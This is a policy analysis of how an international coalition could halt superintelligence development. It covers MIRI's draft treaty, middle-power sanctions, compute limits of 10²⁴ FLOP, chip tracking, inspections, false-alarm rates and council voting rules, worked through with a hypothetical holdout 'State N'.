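MIRI's plan starts with the United States and China, either of which could defeat it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but left everyone else alone, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two would therefore have to bring in or restrain the rest, starting from an executive council on which only they sat. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would require each member to gather its larger clusters of AI chips into monitored sites, help watch the supply chain and let others verify how it used its chips.

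This coalition would have nearly all the leverage from its first day, but it asks the most of the two governments least inclined to join. Much of the leverage also depends on ordinary trade decisions in Washington. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China. If it approved a single Nvidia model, the B30A, for export, that ratio would fall below four. An administration could make that choice for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters of another Nvidia chip, the H200, must show that sales to China will not leave American customers short of capacity. That condition is bound to add to China's doubts about American motives.

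### Middle powers without either

Amadori and co-authors designed an agreement for middle powers to use if both superpowers refuse to take part. Middle powers are states such as Canada or South Korea that have large economies but little chance of leading in AI. If one superpower builds superintelligence, the best they can hope for may be that that superpower respects their independence, so they have a reason to stop both from building it.

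The members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, they would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then full economic isolation, and in extreme cases would claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would tie each penalty to a published limit, so that outsiders knew what to expect and the target could not single out whichever member had acted first for retaliation. It would take effect once the signatories had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population, so that no member had to confront a superpower while the group was still weak. As the group grew, outsiders would lose more by staying out, until one superpower could gain by joining and leaving the other isolated.

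The population threshold comes to about 1.65 billion people, so meeting it probably requires India or a long list of other populous countries. GDP is only a rough guide to leverage. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands together produce less than 4 per cent of the world's output, yet they could severely restrict everyone's supply of new chips. However, Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection.

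That reliance leads to the main objection, that Washington could pressure the members into leaving one by one. Suppose there are twenty members, each can impose a penalty of 1 on any that leaves, and Washington can normally put pressure worth 15 on a country. The first member it approaches would face penalties of 19 from the others, so it stays. But if Washington makes a special effort and gets five members out, the sixth would face penalties of only 14, so it would leave, and the rest would follow.

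The proposal's defenders concede the point and suggest very heavy penalties for defectors. They also argue that members must believe the danger is real, because a government that expects to lose its country will not leave in return for a tariff cut. In the example, if each member puts a value of 5 on staying for that reason, Washington would have to get ten members to leave before the others followed. This conviction helps a good deal, but members must already hold it when the pressure begins.

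Sanctions might also fail if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, because they might then accept enormous economic losses for the chance of dominance. The plan's defenders hope that sanctions would at least slow the two programmes while the members prepared stronger measures, but by then the plan would no longer be peaceful.

Middle powers could also use their leverage for purposes other than a halt. Forethought, a research group, advises them to secure access to frontier AI, build up industries such as semiconductors and robotics, and later bargain for a superintelligence that refuses to crush them. A government could not easily use its chip factories both for this plan and to enforce a halt, because trading chips for access to AI means giving up the option of withholding them.

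### The leaders who signed in September

Twenty-two leaders signed a much milder text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published, on 21 September 2026. They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

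Leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed a call for global oversight of frontier AI models. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and the call is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also does not suggest a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN but wanted practical solutions.

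As the start of a middle-power coalition, the group has about a third of the population it needs. The twenty countries have roughly half a billion people, or 6 per cent of the world's population, and about 15 per cent of its GDP. Even with the whole EU, they would have under 10 per cent of the population. But the Dutch prime minister and the German chancellor signed, so the group includes the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Germany, which makes the optics for ASML's machines. Signing a call for testing is a much smaller step than agreeing to stop those exports, which earn both countries a lot of money.

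Some writers think only modest steps are realistic. In *A World Rearmed*, Caballero-Anthony (2026) argues that arms control in general now falls to middle powers and regional groups, working through quiet diplomacy and shared norms rather than grand treaties. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* proposes a similar role for AI middle powers and recommends that they work closely with Silicon Valley. Neither approach would stop N, but the proposed institution could give a later coalition the inspectors and meeting place it needs.

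### What members can withhold

A treaty cannot bind a country that refuses to join, but it can require members to treat such a country differently, which would affect it. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues that existing tools, such as export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, would be enough to deter outsiders. Such tools have worked much better in some cases than in others.

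Under export controls, a government forbids its own companies to sell certain goods to N and punishes those that do. The United States has restricted sales to China of chip-making equipment and, since October 2022, advanced AI chips. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them. The controls are a large part of why Huawei lags so far behind Nvidia, but they haven't stopped Chinese AI development, and some restricted chips still reach China. Epoch AI estimated how many by tracing chips that left legitimate supply chains and, separately, by studying the market for them inside China. The two estimates overlap, with a combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Malaysia is probably one route, since China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports.

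A coalition that included China would close the largest smuggling market, and MIRI proposes that the coalition track each new chip from the factory. But N needs very few chips. The median estimate of chips smuggled into China is enough to fill N's facility 66 times.

**Trade limits on non-parties.** The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties agreed to stop trading those chemicals with non-parties and to refuse their products, such as refrigerators, if these contained the chemicals. Non-parties that could show they were following the rules anyway were exempt, so the ban targeted conduct more than membership. The protocol could take effect only when at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so outsiders faced a large closed market from the start. Every UN member has since joined, and the world has phased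 out nearly all of the chemicals.

Trade limits were only part of the reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and China and India held out until the members had created a fund in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs. MIRI's version of the trade limits would ban imports of AI services from non-parties. That seems workable for a chatbot, but less so for a car or drug designed with AI's help. The Montreal parties had the same problem with goods made using the chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that a ban on such goods was not feasible.

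**Market access tied to certification.** Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international body certify jurisdictions whose governments regulate AI developers properly. Members would then ban imports of goods that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and ban exports of AI chips to them. A company in N could lose foreign customers because its government's rules were lax, which would give it a reason to lobby for better ones. Nobody has tried this for AI, but the American aviation regulator does something similar. It downgraded India's safety oversight in January 2014, which prevented Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States, and restored the rating in April 2015 after India had corrected the faults. N's companies may have less to lose than India, which badly wanted those flights.

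**Public lists.** The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of jurisdictions with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then check transactions with those places more carefully, or avoid them. The task force named 23 jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001, and by 2006 it had removed them all after they changed their laws. Kida and Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that being on the milder of the current lists cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The lists have affected North Korea much less because it has few banking ties left.

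A list of AI holdouts could work similarly if cloud companies, insurers and chip dealers acted on it. It would suit a coalition that wants to be predictable, because the coalition can state in each entry why it listed N and what N must do to be removed. It would also hurt many people in N who have nothing to do with the data centre.

**Interdiction.** In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the cargo continue because no law allowed anyone to seize it. The following year President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members promise to stop shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction. More than a hundred states have endorsed it. It creates no new legal powers, so members rely on those they already have, such as searching ships in their own ports or under their own flags. They can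 also ask another state in advance for permission to search ships under its flag.

The best-known success of the Proliferation Security Initiative came in October 2003, when Germany and Italy diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme two months later, though analysts dispute how much the initiative contributed, since secret talks with Libya had already begun. China has never joined the initiative. When South Korea joined fully in 2009, North Korea called it a declaration of war, so even a promise to search ships can be taken for an attack.

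AI chips would be harder to intercept than centrifuges or missiles. Two large cargo planes could probably carry servers with 10,000 H100s, so customs officers at airports would be more useful than warships.

### What outsiders could gain by joining

MIRI would pair these penalties with benefits. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved work, and poorer members would get technical help. The richest members would bear most of the cost of monitoring, which would otherwise weigh heavily on small states with little intelligence capacity.

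Benefits also avoid a weakness of threats. In the earlier example of a vague threat, N carried on because defiance added only 5 to the punishment it expected, (*p* − *q*)*C*, while the benefit *B* of continuing was 10. If compliance also brings a benefit *J*, N stops whenever

(*p* − *q*)*C* + *J* > *B*

so any *J* above 5 would be enough, without a stronger threat. N has to believe that the benefit will arrive and last, of course, and a coalition that can switch off N's access to its computers keeps a new hold over N. A share in something N would own, such as a hospital system or a power station, might be more convincing.

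MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of pressure on holdouts. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, which suggests that penalties do little against a government that values the banned technology more than its people's prosperity.

### Developers who refuse inside a member state

Each member would also have to stop companies on its own territory, where it has far more power. It could require a licence for any training run above the limit, so that prosecutors would only have to prove that a developer had no licence, not that the run was dangerous. If a developer ignored an order to stop, the member could order the few companies that supply its computing power to cut it off. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon.

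The United States showed in 2026 that a government can act quickly under existing law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a company that cannot separate its foreign users and staff from the rest may have to shut everyone out.

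However, Anthropic suspended finished models, which leaves a developer free to train the next one, so this was not a halt in the sense used here. *Fortune* also describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted some frontier systems and released others selectively, with few rules and little transparency. A company can survive a few weeks of that, but a foreign government watching would have learned that Washington can stop a model and little about when it will.

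A developer that expects a permanent halt might move abroad. Its staff can leave easily, and so can its trained model, which is a set of files. The chips are harder to move, and the destination may have few of its own. But the developer could rent chips over the internet from a third country, so members would have to check who uses their data centres as well as who owns them.

To prevent relocation, MIRI's draft would forbid members' citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere. Members would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to holdout states, and those who continued banned research abroad would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for safer research jobs, making experts more expensive for holdouts to hire. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary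 skills, so these measures are at least possible to administer. But they would severely restrict people who acquired their skills legally, and N's government is unlikely to be reassured if the coalition arrests one of its scientists at a foreign airport.

### What State N would feel, and when

N already has its chips, which restricts what the coalition can do quickly. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, N's facility would pass that limit in three days, sooner than any embargo could work.

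Cutting off rented computing would take effect first. If N was supplementing its own chips with foreign cloud services, members could end that within days. Losing spare parts and technical support would probably begin to hurt within months. If 5 per cent of N's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about 7,700 after five years.

N would also find it hard to grow. Its present facility would need four years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size that outside analysts estimate for the largest models of 2025. New chips could cut that time sharply, so by blocking them, export controls and interdiction could keep N away from the frontier, though not below MIRI's limit. This assumes that China takes part.

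N would not necessarily grow weaker over time, though. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip remained in use for training frontier models until 3.9 years after its release. Developers move on from older chips because they keep buying better ones, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity still doubles every nine months. Under a halt, the coalition's frontier would stop advancing, so N's chips would fall behind much more slowly. Better algorithms could meanwhile make those chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If N could keep up that pace alone, its capabilities would grow unless it lost at least two-thirds of its chips every year. It almost certainly couldn't, since the trend reflects the work of researchers worldwide, and MIRI expects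 that a state with little computing power would need many years to make up for that lack. But because N could still improve its algorithms, an embargo on chips needs some control on research as well.

Import bans and a public listing would take longer to work, perhaps a year or more, and their effect would depend on what else N sells abroad. They would hurt a trading country with large banks badly but might hardly affect a poor and isolated one, whose government could blame the coalition for any hardship.

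The coalition could also offer to buy N's chips. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so buying N's whole stock at the price of new chips would cost about $310 million, probably much less than prolonged sanctions would cost the members. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, and nobody took that for an attack. Other governments might then buy chips in the hope of selling them at a profit, but they would have to get them from the coalition's own suppliers. The offer would work only if N valued the money more than the model and the offer arrived before the training run finished.

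## The prohibited line, and proof that it was crossed

Any enforcement action against State N starts with a claim that N has done something forbidden. If the rule was as vague as a ban on "dangerous AI", the claim will look like a pretext to N, and probably to other states watching. A numerical limit lets N's engineers calculate whether they would break the rule before they switch anything on.

Governments can agree on an exact limit and still disagree about whether one of them has crossed it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. During the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding that limit, and seismologists argued over whether it had. Shock waves travel better through the rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test looked bigger than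 an American one of the same size.

### Where MIRI would draw the line

Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, let officials examine the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. Owners would also have to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility, where they could keep using it for permitted work.

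Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They limit training FLOP instead, which a developer can calculate in advance. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had gone over 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale.

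The cluster limit supports the training limit because sixteen chips would take years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Few private individuals own that many chips. A lower limit would affect more hobbyists and be harder to enforce, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

Under the draft, officials must assume that any unauthorised run over the limit aims at superintelligence. The coalition therefore doesn't have to prove what N intended, which it probably couldn't do. But if N used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model to translate its national languages, the coalition would have to treat that as a superintelligence project. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and the coalition could reassure N by letting non-parties apply for them too.

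### How the limits age

Better algorithms would weaken both limits. Historically, they have cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit would match the largest models of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in less than six years. To keep the same control over capability, the coalition would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half.

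Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery in N could make the published limit far too high without anyone outside N knowing.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation above 10²¹. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 would have achieved what took 9 × 10²⁴ in 2023, so MIRI's draft, which uses the same 10²⁴ limit, would permit considerably more capable models than Miotti's would have in 2023. Miotti expected this problem and wanted governments to review the limits at least once a year.

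Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question. MIRI's training limit does not count this computation, because it does not change the model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not clearly capable enough for their everyday use to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement may already be out of date, because fifteen months later Amodei was asking for a limit on the role of AI systems in building their successors.

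MIRI proposes banning research that would make training more efficient and letting officials adjust the limits. The agreement's director-general could change either limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the leading members approved it. This is sensible protection against a sudden discovery, but it makes the rule less predictable, because N could start a legal training run and be over a newly lowered limit two days later.

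The coalition could give runs already under way a few days to stop before counting them as breaches. It could also publish a schedule of yearly reductions in the limits. N would then have a reason to train as much as it could before each reduction, but the limits are so low that the extra training would probably do little harm.

### How quickly N could cross it

Scher and colleagues assume that chips work at 50 per cent of their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On that assumption, one H100-equivalent performs about 4.95 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, and the time to reach the limit in seconds is

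10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4.95 × 10¹⁴)

For N's 10,000 chips this comes to about 56 hours. N could reach the limit in about 28 hours by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with them and the draft counts those operations in full.

The draft sets deadlines for handling suspected breaches. A member that suspects another notifies it, and the suspect must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the leading members can approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another member's request. The suspect must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. Even if the leading members decide instantly, these steps can take 6 days.

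| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP completed after 6 days | Share of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 56 hours | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 per cent |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 2.6 × 10²³ | 0.05 per cent |
| 16 | 4 years | 4.1 × 10²¹ | Under 0.001 per cent |

So even if the coalition became suspicious in the first minute of N's run, the run would be at more than twice the limit by the time inspectors arrived. The members could skip the exchange of letters and order an inspection immediately. In principle, inspectors could then arrive while the run was still legal, but the members would probably learn of it too late. N has also not joined the agreement, so none of these deadlines bind it.

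However, a training run can cross the line before it becomes dangerous. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 117 days. Models trained with about that much compute in 2025 were not superintelligent, so a dangerous run would presumably take longer. But two years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate would reduce the 117 days to 13, and a 6-day procedure would then use nearly half the time available.

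With today's algorithms, the coalition would have no reason to attack N's facility in hour 57. N's generals would have less to fear if the agreement ruled out such an attack, for example by reserving the harshest measures for runs far above the limit.

### What the coalition can learn from outside

Some evidence is available whether or not N cooperates, and some requires N to let people in.

| Evidence | What it can show | Use in N without inspectors | Readiness in late 2026 |
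|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What the owner admits to having | Only if N volunteers them | Ready, but weak unless someone checks them |
| Chip tracking | How many chips N bought | Good, from sellers' records abroad | Ready for past sales; tracking every new chip would need a new system |
| Power use | That a large site is running | Fair, from power lines and heat | Ready for sites of about 10,000 chips or more |
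| Satellite images | Where a site is and roughly how big | Good for large sites | Ready for sites of about 10,000 chips or more |
| Signals and cyber intelligence | Plans, messages, perhaps the training itself | Possible, if an intelligence service gets access | In use, with unpredictable results |
| Whistleblowers | What the chips are doing and why | Possible, if they can get word out | Ready, but nobody can count on one |
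| Challenge inspections | Which chips are there and what they are running | None | Ready in practical terms, but untested for AI |
| Monitoring devices on or beside chips | Whether the chips are training a model | None | Mostly still in development |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, whereas a state may not need a single conspicuous building, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. The coalition could use sellers' records to estimate roughly how many chips N has, apart from smuggled ones, and N's government could not withhold records that foreign companies keep.

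N's facility is about as small as outsiders can reliably find. Its chips alone draw 7 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling might double that. Such a site needs a large power connection and gives off heat that infrared satellites may detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips but are unsure about those with 1,000. If N divided its chips among ten ordinary buildings, satellite images would be an unreliable way to find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects such images to be most useful when combined with inspections of the suspected sites, but in N the coalition would have only the images.

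These methods also don't show what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could distinguish training from ordinary use if a capable state tried to disguise the training. From outside, the coalition can probably prove that N has an undeclared cluster, but not that N has trained anything above 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster doesn't prove such a run, because N may simply be using it to run a chatbot and, unlike the coalition's members, never agreed to declare clusters of that size.

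An engineer at the facility could say what it is training. MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers anonymous channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for them and their families. It also voids contract terms, such as non-disclosure agreements, that would stop them from reporting violations. But the members can't protect an engineer who is still in N, and N's government would probably describe the programme as recruiting spies.

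Intercepted messages and hacked computers might also reveal the run. The draft counts cyber operations as a legitimate way to monitor, and members promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring. N has made no such promise, so its engineers can remove foreign software from their cooling systems without breaking a commitment. N could also leave false information for the hackers to find. In AI Frontiers, Arnold warns that states may use disinformation to make their AI projects look less advanced than they are, to avoid sabotage.

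### What inspectors could add

Inspection is the most mature of the methods that need N's consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site visits as an established way to check where exported chips are, and video inspections as relatively established.

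The right to demand a visit at short notice has a weaker record. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member that right, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. Governments have also found it hard to agree on how many visits to allow. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to the number of on-site inspections a year. The United States wanted about seven, and the Soviet Union would accept three. Later that year they banned tests everywhere except underground, where cheating was hardest to detect. MIRI's draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each member state.

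Once inside, inspectors could count N's chips fairly quickly, but finding out what they were used for last month would be much harder. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find traces of uranium years after somebody removed it. A training run leaves no such residue, and N could copy the finished model to another site and delete the records. Under the draft, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before inspectors enter, but N could also send the model out over a cable.

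Inspectors could instead use a method that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which the owner logs everything its chips do and inspectors rerun parts of the work on computers that both sides trust. If the log covers nearly all of the chips' time, too little remains for a secret run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours, and N's facility has 7.2 million in a 30-day month. N would have to account for more than 92 per cent of those hours to show that it had made no such run.

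These audits catch false declarations after the fact, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, while continuous checks on the chips can catch a forbidden run in progress. Both methods cover only chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a developer that does forbidden research on a secret cluster, then uses its larger, monitored cluster for the training.

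N could also make training impractical in a way that inspectors could easily confirm. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. If N connected small groups of chips only through slow links, it could keep running its chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model. Inspectors would have to check the cables from time to time but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

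More elaborate tools, such as tamper-resistant processors that would sit beside each chip and check its work, are not ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of these processors could be ready to install in under two years. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a small group of engineers is working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. But David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, concluded in December in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools could not yet be deployed. He expects that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this kind of shutdown as a last resort, with states switching off their chips and letting inspectors from rival states confirm it.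 The chips' owners would then lose all income from them.

### False alarms

In the earlier example of suspicious build-ups, false alarms outnumbered real bids for superintelligence. Inspections can change that. Suppose the coalition suspects 1,000 sites, and 20 of them (2 per cent) are in breach. It tests them all from outside, using images, power data and sales records. The test catches 90 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the compliant sites. It flags 18 sites that are in breach and 49 that are not, so only about 27 per cent of the flagged sites are in breach.

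Suppose inspectors then visit all 67 flagged sites, where they detect 95 per cent of breaches and raise a false alarm at 1 per cent of compliant sites. On average, they correctly report about 17 sites and wrongly report 0.5, so about 97 per cent of the sites they report are in breach. About three of the original 20 breaches go unconfirmed.

The second result depends on the two tests making independent mistakes. A large cluster that serves a chatbot might mislead both satellite analysts and inspectors. If inspectors wrongly reported 20 per cent of the innocent sites that had already misled the analysts, only about 64 per cent of the sites the inspectors reported would be guilty. A second test helps most when it uses different evidence, such as the chips' logs instead of their heat.

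If N refused to admit inspectors, the coalition would have only its 27 per cent estimate and the refusal itself, which is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 95 per cent of guilty states would refuse, and that 40 per cent of innocent ones would too, to protect military or commercial secrets. A refusal would then raise the probability that N is guilty from 27 to about 47 per cent. If the coalition offered a less intrusive check, such as inspecting only the cables, fewer innocent states would have a reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence. If 10 per cent of innocent states would refuse instead of 40, a refusal would raise the probability to about 78 per cent.

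The probability of guilt that the coalition should require before acting depends on the action. A 27 per cent chance may justify delaying a shipment of chips while N answers questions, because the coalition can release the shipment later. It is much too low to justify destroying a building with people in it, unless the coalition believes that waiting would be catastrophic. Waiting is unlikely to be catastrophic for a facility of N's size, since N would need years to train a model as large as the biggest of 2025.

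### Who judges, and what everyone else can see

In MIRI's draft, a technical body collects the evidence and passes all of it to the United States and China, and each of them also investigates independently. Scher and colleagues think neither country would accept less, and they are probably right. But the two leading AI powers would be accusing N on evidence that only they had seen in full, and both would gain if N stopped.

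The coalition could separate finding the facts from deciding what to do about them. In 2018 Britain said somebody had used a particular nerve agent in Salisbury and blamed Russia. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, sent its own team, which confirmed the identity of the chemical but did not say who was responsible. Russia still rejected the accusation, but other governments no longer had to take Britain's word about the chemical. A panel of engineers, some from third parties, could likewise report how many chips N has and what they appear to be doing. The members would then decide how to respond, by whatever vote they had agreed on.

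Much of the outside evidence is easy to publish. Anyone can buy commercial satellite images, trade statistics are often public, and Scher and colleagues note that electricity data is usually less sensitive than other intelligence. But this evidence shows only that N has the chips. The best evidence of a training run would come from an engineer at the facility or from software inside its network, and publishing it could put the engineer in prison or lead N to find the software. Intelligence services also commonly share information on condition that it not be passed on without permission, so a member might be unable to publish the evidence it receives.

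Photographs would be weaker proof than they have been with missiles. In 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and they were hard to explain away. A photograph of N's facility would show a large building with cooling equipment on the roof. The coalition would have to ask other governments to trust its account of what was happening inside, and many of them remember American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

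An inspection can turn secret evidence into evidence that the coalition can share. If an engineer's tip leads inspectors to a building, their report can describe what they found there without mentioning the engineer. The International Atomic Energy Agency tried something similar in February 1993, when its board saw American satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites in North Korea and called for an inspection. North Korea refused to let the inspectors in and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

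*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's draft, accompanied a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under it, an international agency would keep information about declared training runs private unless it found a violation, and would then give every member enough to judge for itself. The later draft guarantees that information only to the United States and China. The earlier rule would do more to convince smaller members, and the coalition could extend it to undeclared runs and share the information with N as well. N could then correct honest mistakes, perhaps by showing that the coalition had counted the same shipment of chips twice. But N would also learn which of its buildings the coalition had missed.

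## Deciding to act when members disagree

After analysts or inspectors report on State N, the coalition's members must decide whether to act, and some will probably disagree. One member may buy N's oil, and another may have wanted N weakened for years. Any rule they use to decide can let them halt a project that broke no limit or prevent them from halting one that did. Changing the rule to make one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common, unless the members also get better at judging whether a limit was broken.

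### Two councils

MIRI's two drafts of 2025 set very different rules for acting when members disagree. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up an executive council of fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) each have a seat, and the parties elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and nobody has a veto. A simple majority can approve a challenge inspection, find that a party has violated the treaty, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Only a few decisions, such as appointing the director-general or exempting a use of AI from the limits, need a two-thirds majority.

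Eight votes are a majority of fifteen, so the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones. The elected members could also meet without the permanent ones, because the council needs only two-thirds of its members, or ten, to be present. But if one elected member joined the permanent members in a walkout, the council could not meet.

The United States and China are very unlikely to accept this, because eight elected members could call for sanctions on either of them even if those eight together owned very few of the world's AI chips and had no means of making the sanctions hurt.

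In the November draft, Scher and colleagues replaced the council's fifteen members with two, the United States and China. Others may join the council later, though MIRI's summary describes the pair as its members "initially and perhaps ultimately". The council can take a positive decision only by consensus. It may invite other governments to debate but not to vote. The two members can also amend the agreement by themselves, so they could change another party's obligations without its consent.

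Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where the power lies, and that a small council can adapt the agreement quickly. Requiring consensus also prevents either country from relaxing the limits alone, but it lets either one block the investigation of a violation. A challenge inspection needs both votes, and the text doesn't require an accused member to abstain, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory or in a friendly country.

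The harm a veto does depends on what happens if nobody decides anything. A veto stops a member's declared training run above the reporting limit, because the run needs both countries' approval. But N's undeclared run needs no approval, so vetoing action against it lets it continue.

### Acting before the vote

Both drafts also let a single party bypass the council. Under Article XII, which is nearly identical in the two texts, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The party that wants to act judges the evidence. It should try milder measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, unless there is an emergency, and it also judges whether there is one. The council reviews the action only afterwards.

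The members must vote before they send inspectors to a data centre, but any one of them may sabotage or bomb it without a vote. N would therefore have to satisfy the most nervous member of the coalition, as it did under MAIM. Requiring consensus could make this worse. If China vetoed every joint measure against N, the United States could say it had tried the alternatives and only force was left.

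Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security. They would rather put the threat in writing, so that potential violators understand it better and the agreement can attach conditions to it. They also hope the short deadlines for settling disputes will persuade members to wait for a ruling.

The first argument is correct that a frightened nuclear power will not wait for a committee. Article XII recognizes this, but it also commits the other parties not to retaliate against a measured protective action, which makes acting alone less risky than it would be without the agreement.

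The later review is supposed to discourage abuse, and it is much stronger in the book's draft, where a majority of the council could find that an action was unnecessary or disproportionate, and the council would report to all the parties. In the November draft, such a finding would presumably need consensus, so the United States and China, the two members best able to attack N, could each veto a finding against itself.

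The drafts contain a better model for urgent decisions. The director-general can change the training limits in an emergency, but the changes lapse unless the council confirms them. The coalition could treat urgent enforcement the same way. A member acting alone could take only steps that it can reverse, such as cutting off N's rented computing, and those steps would end after a fixed period unless others agreed to them. This would not work for strikes, because the destruction cannot be reversed.

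### How many votes

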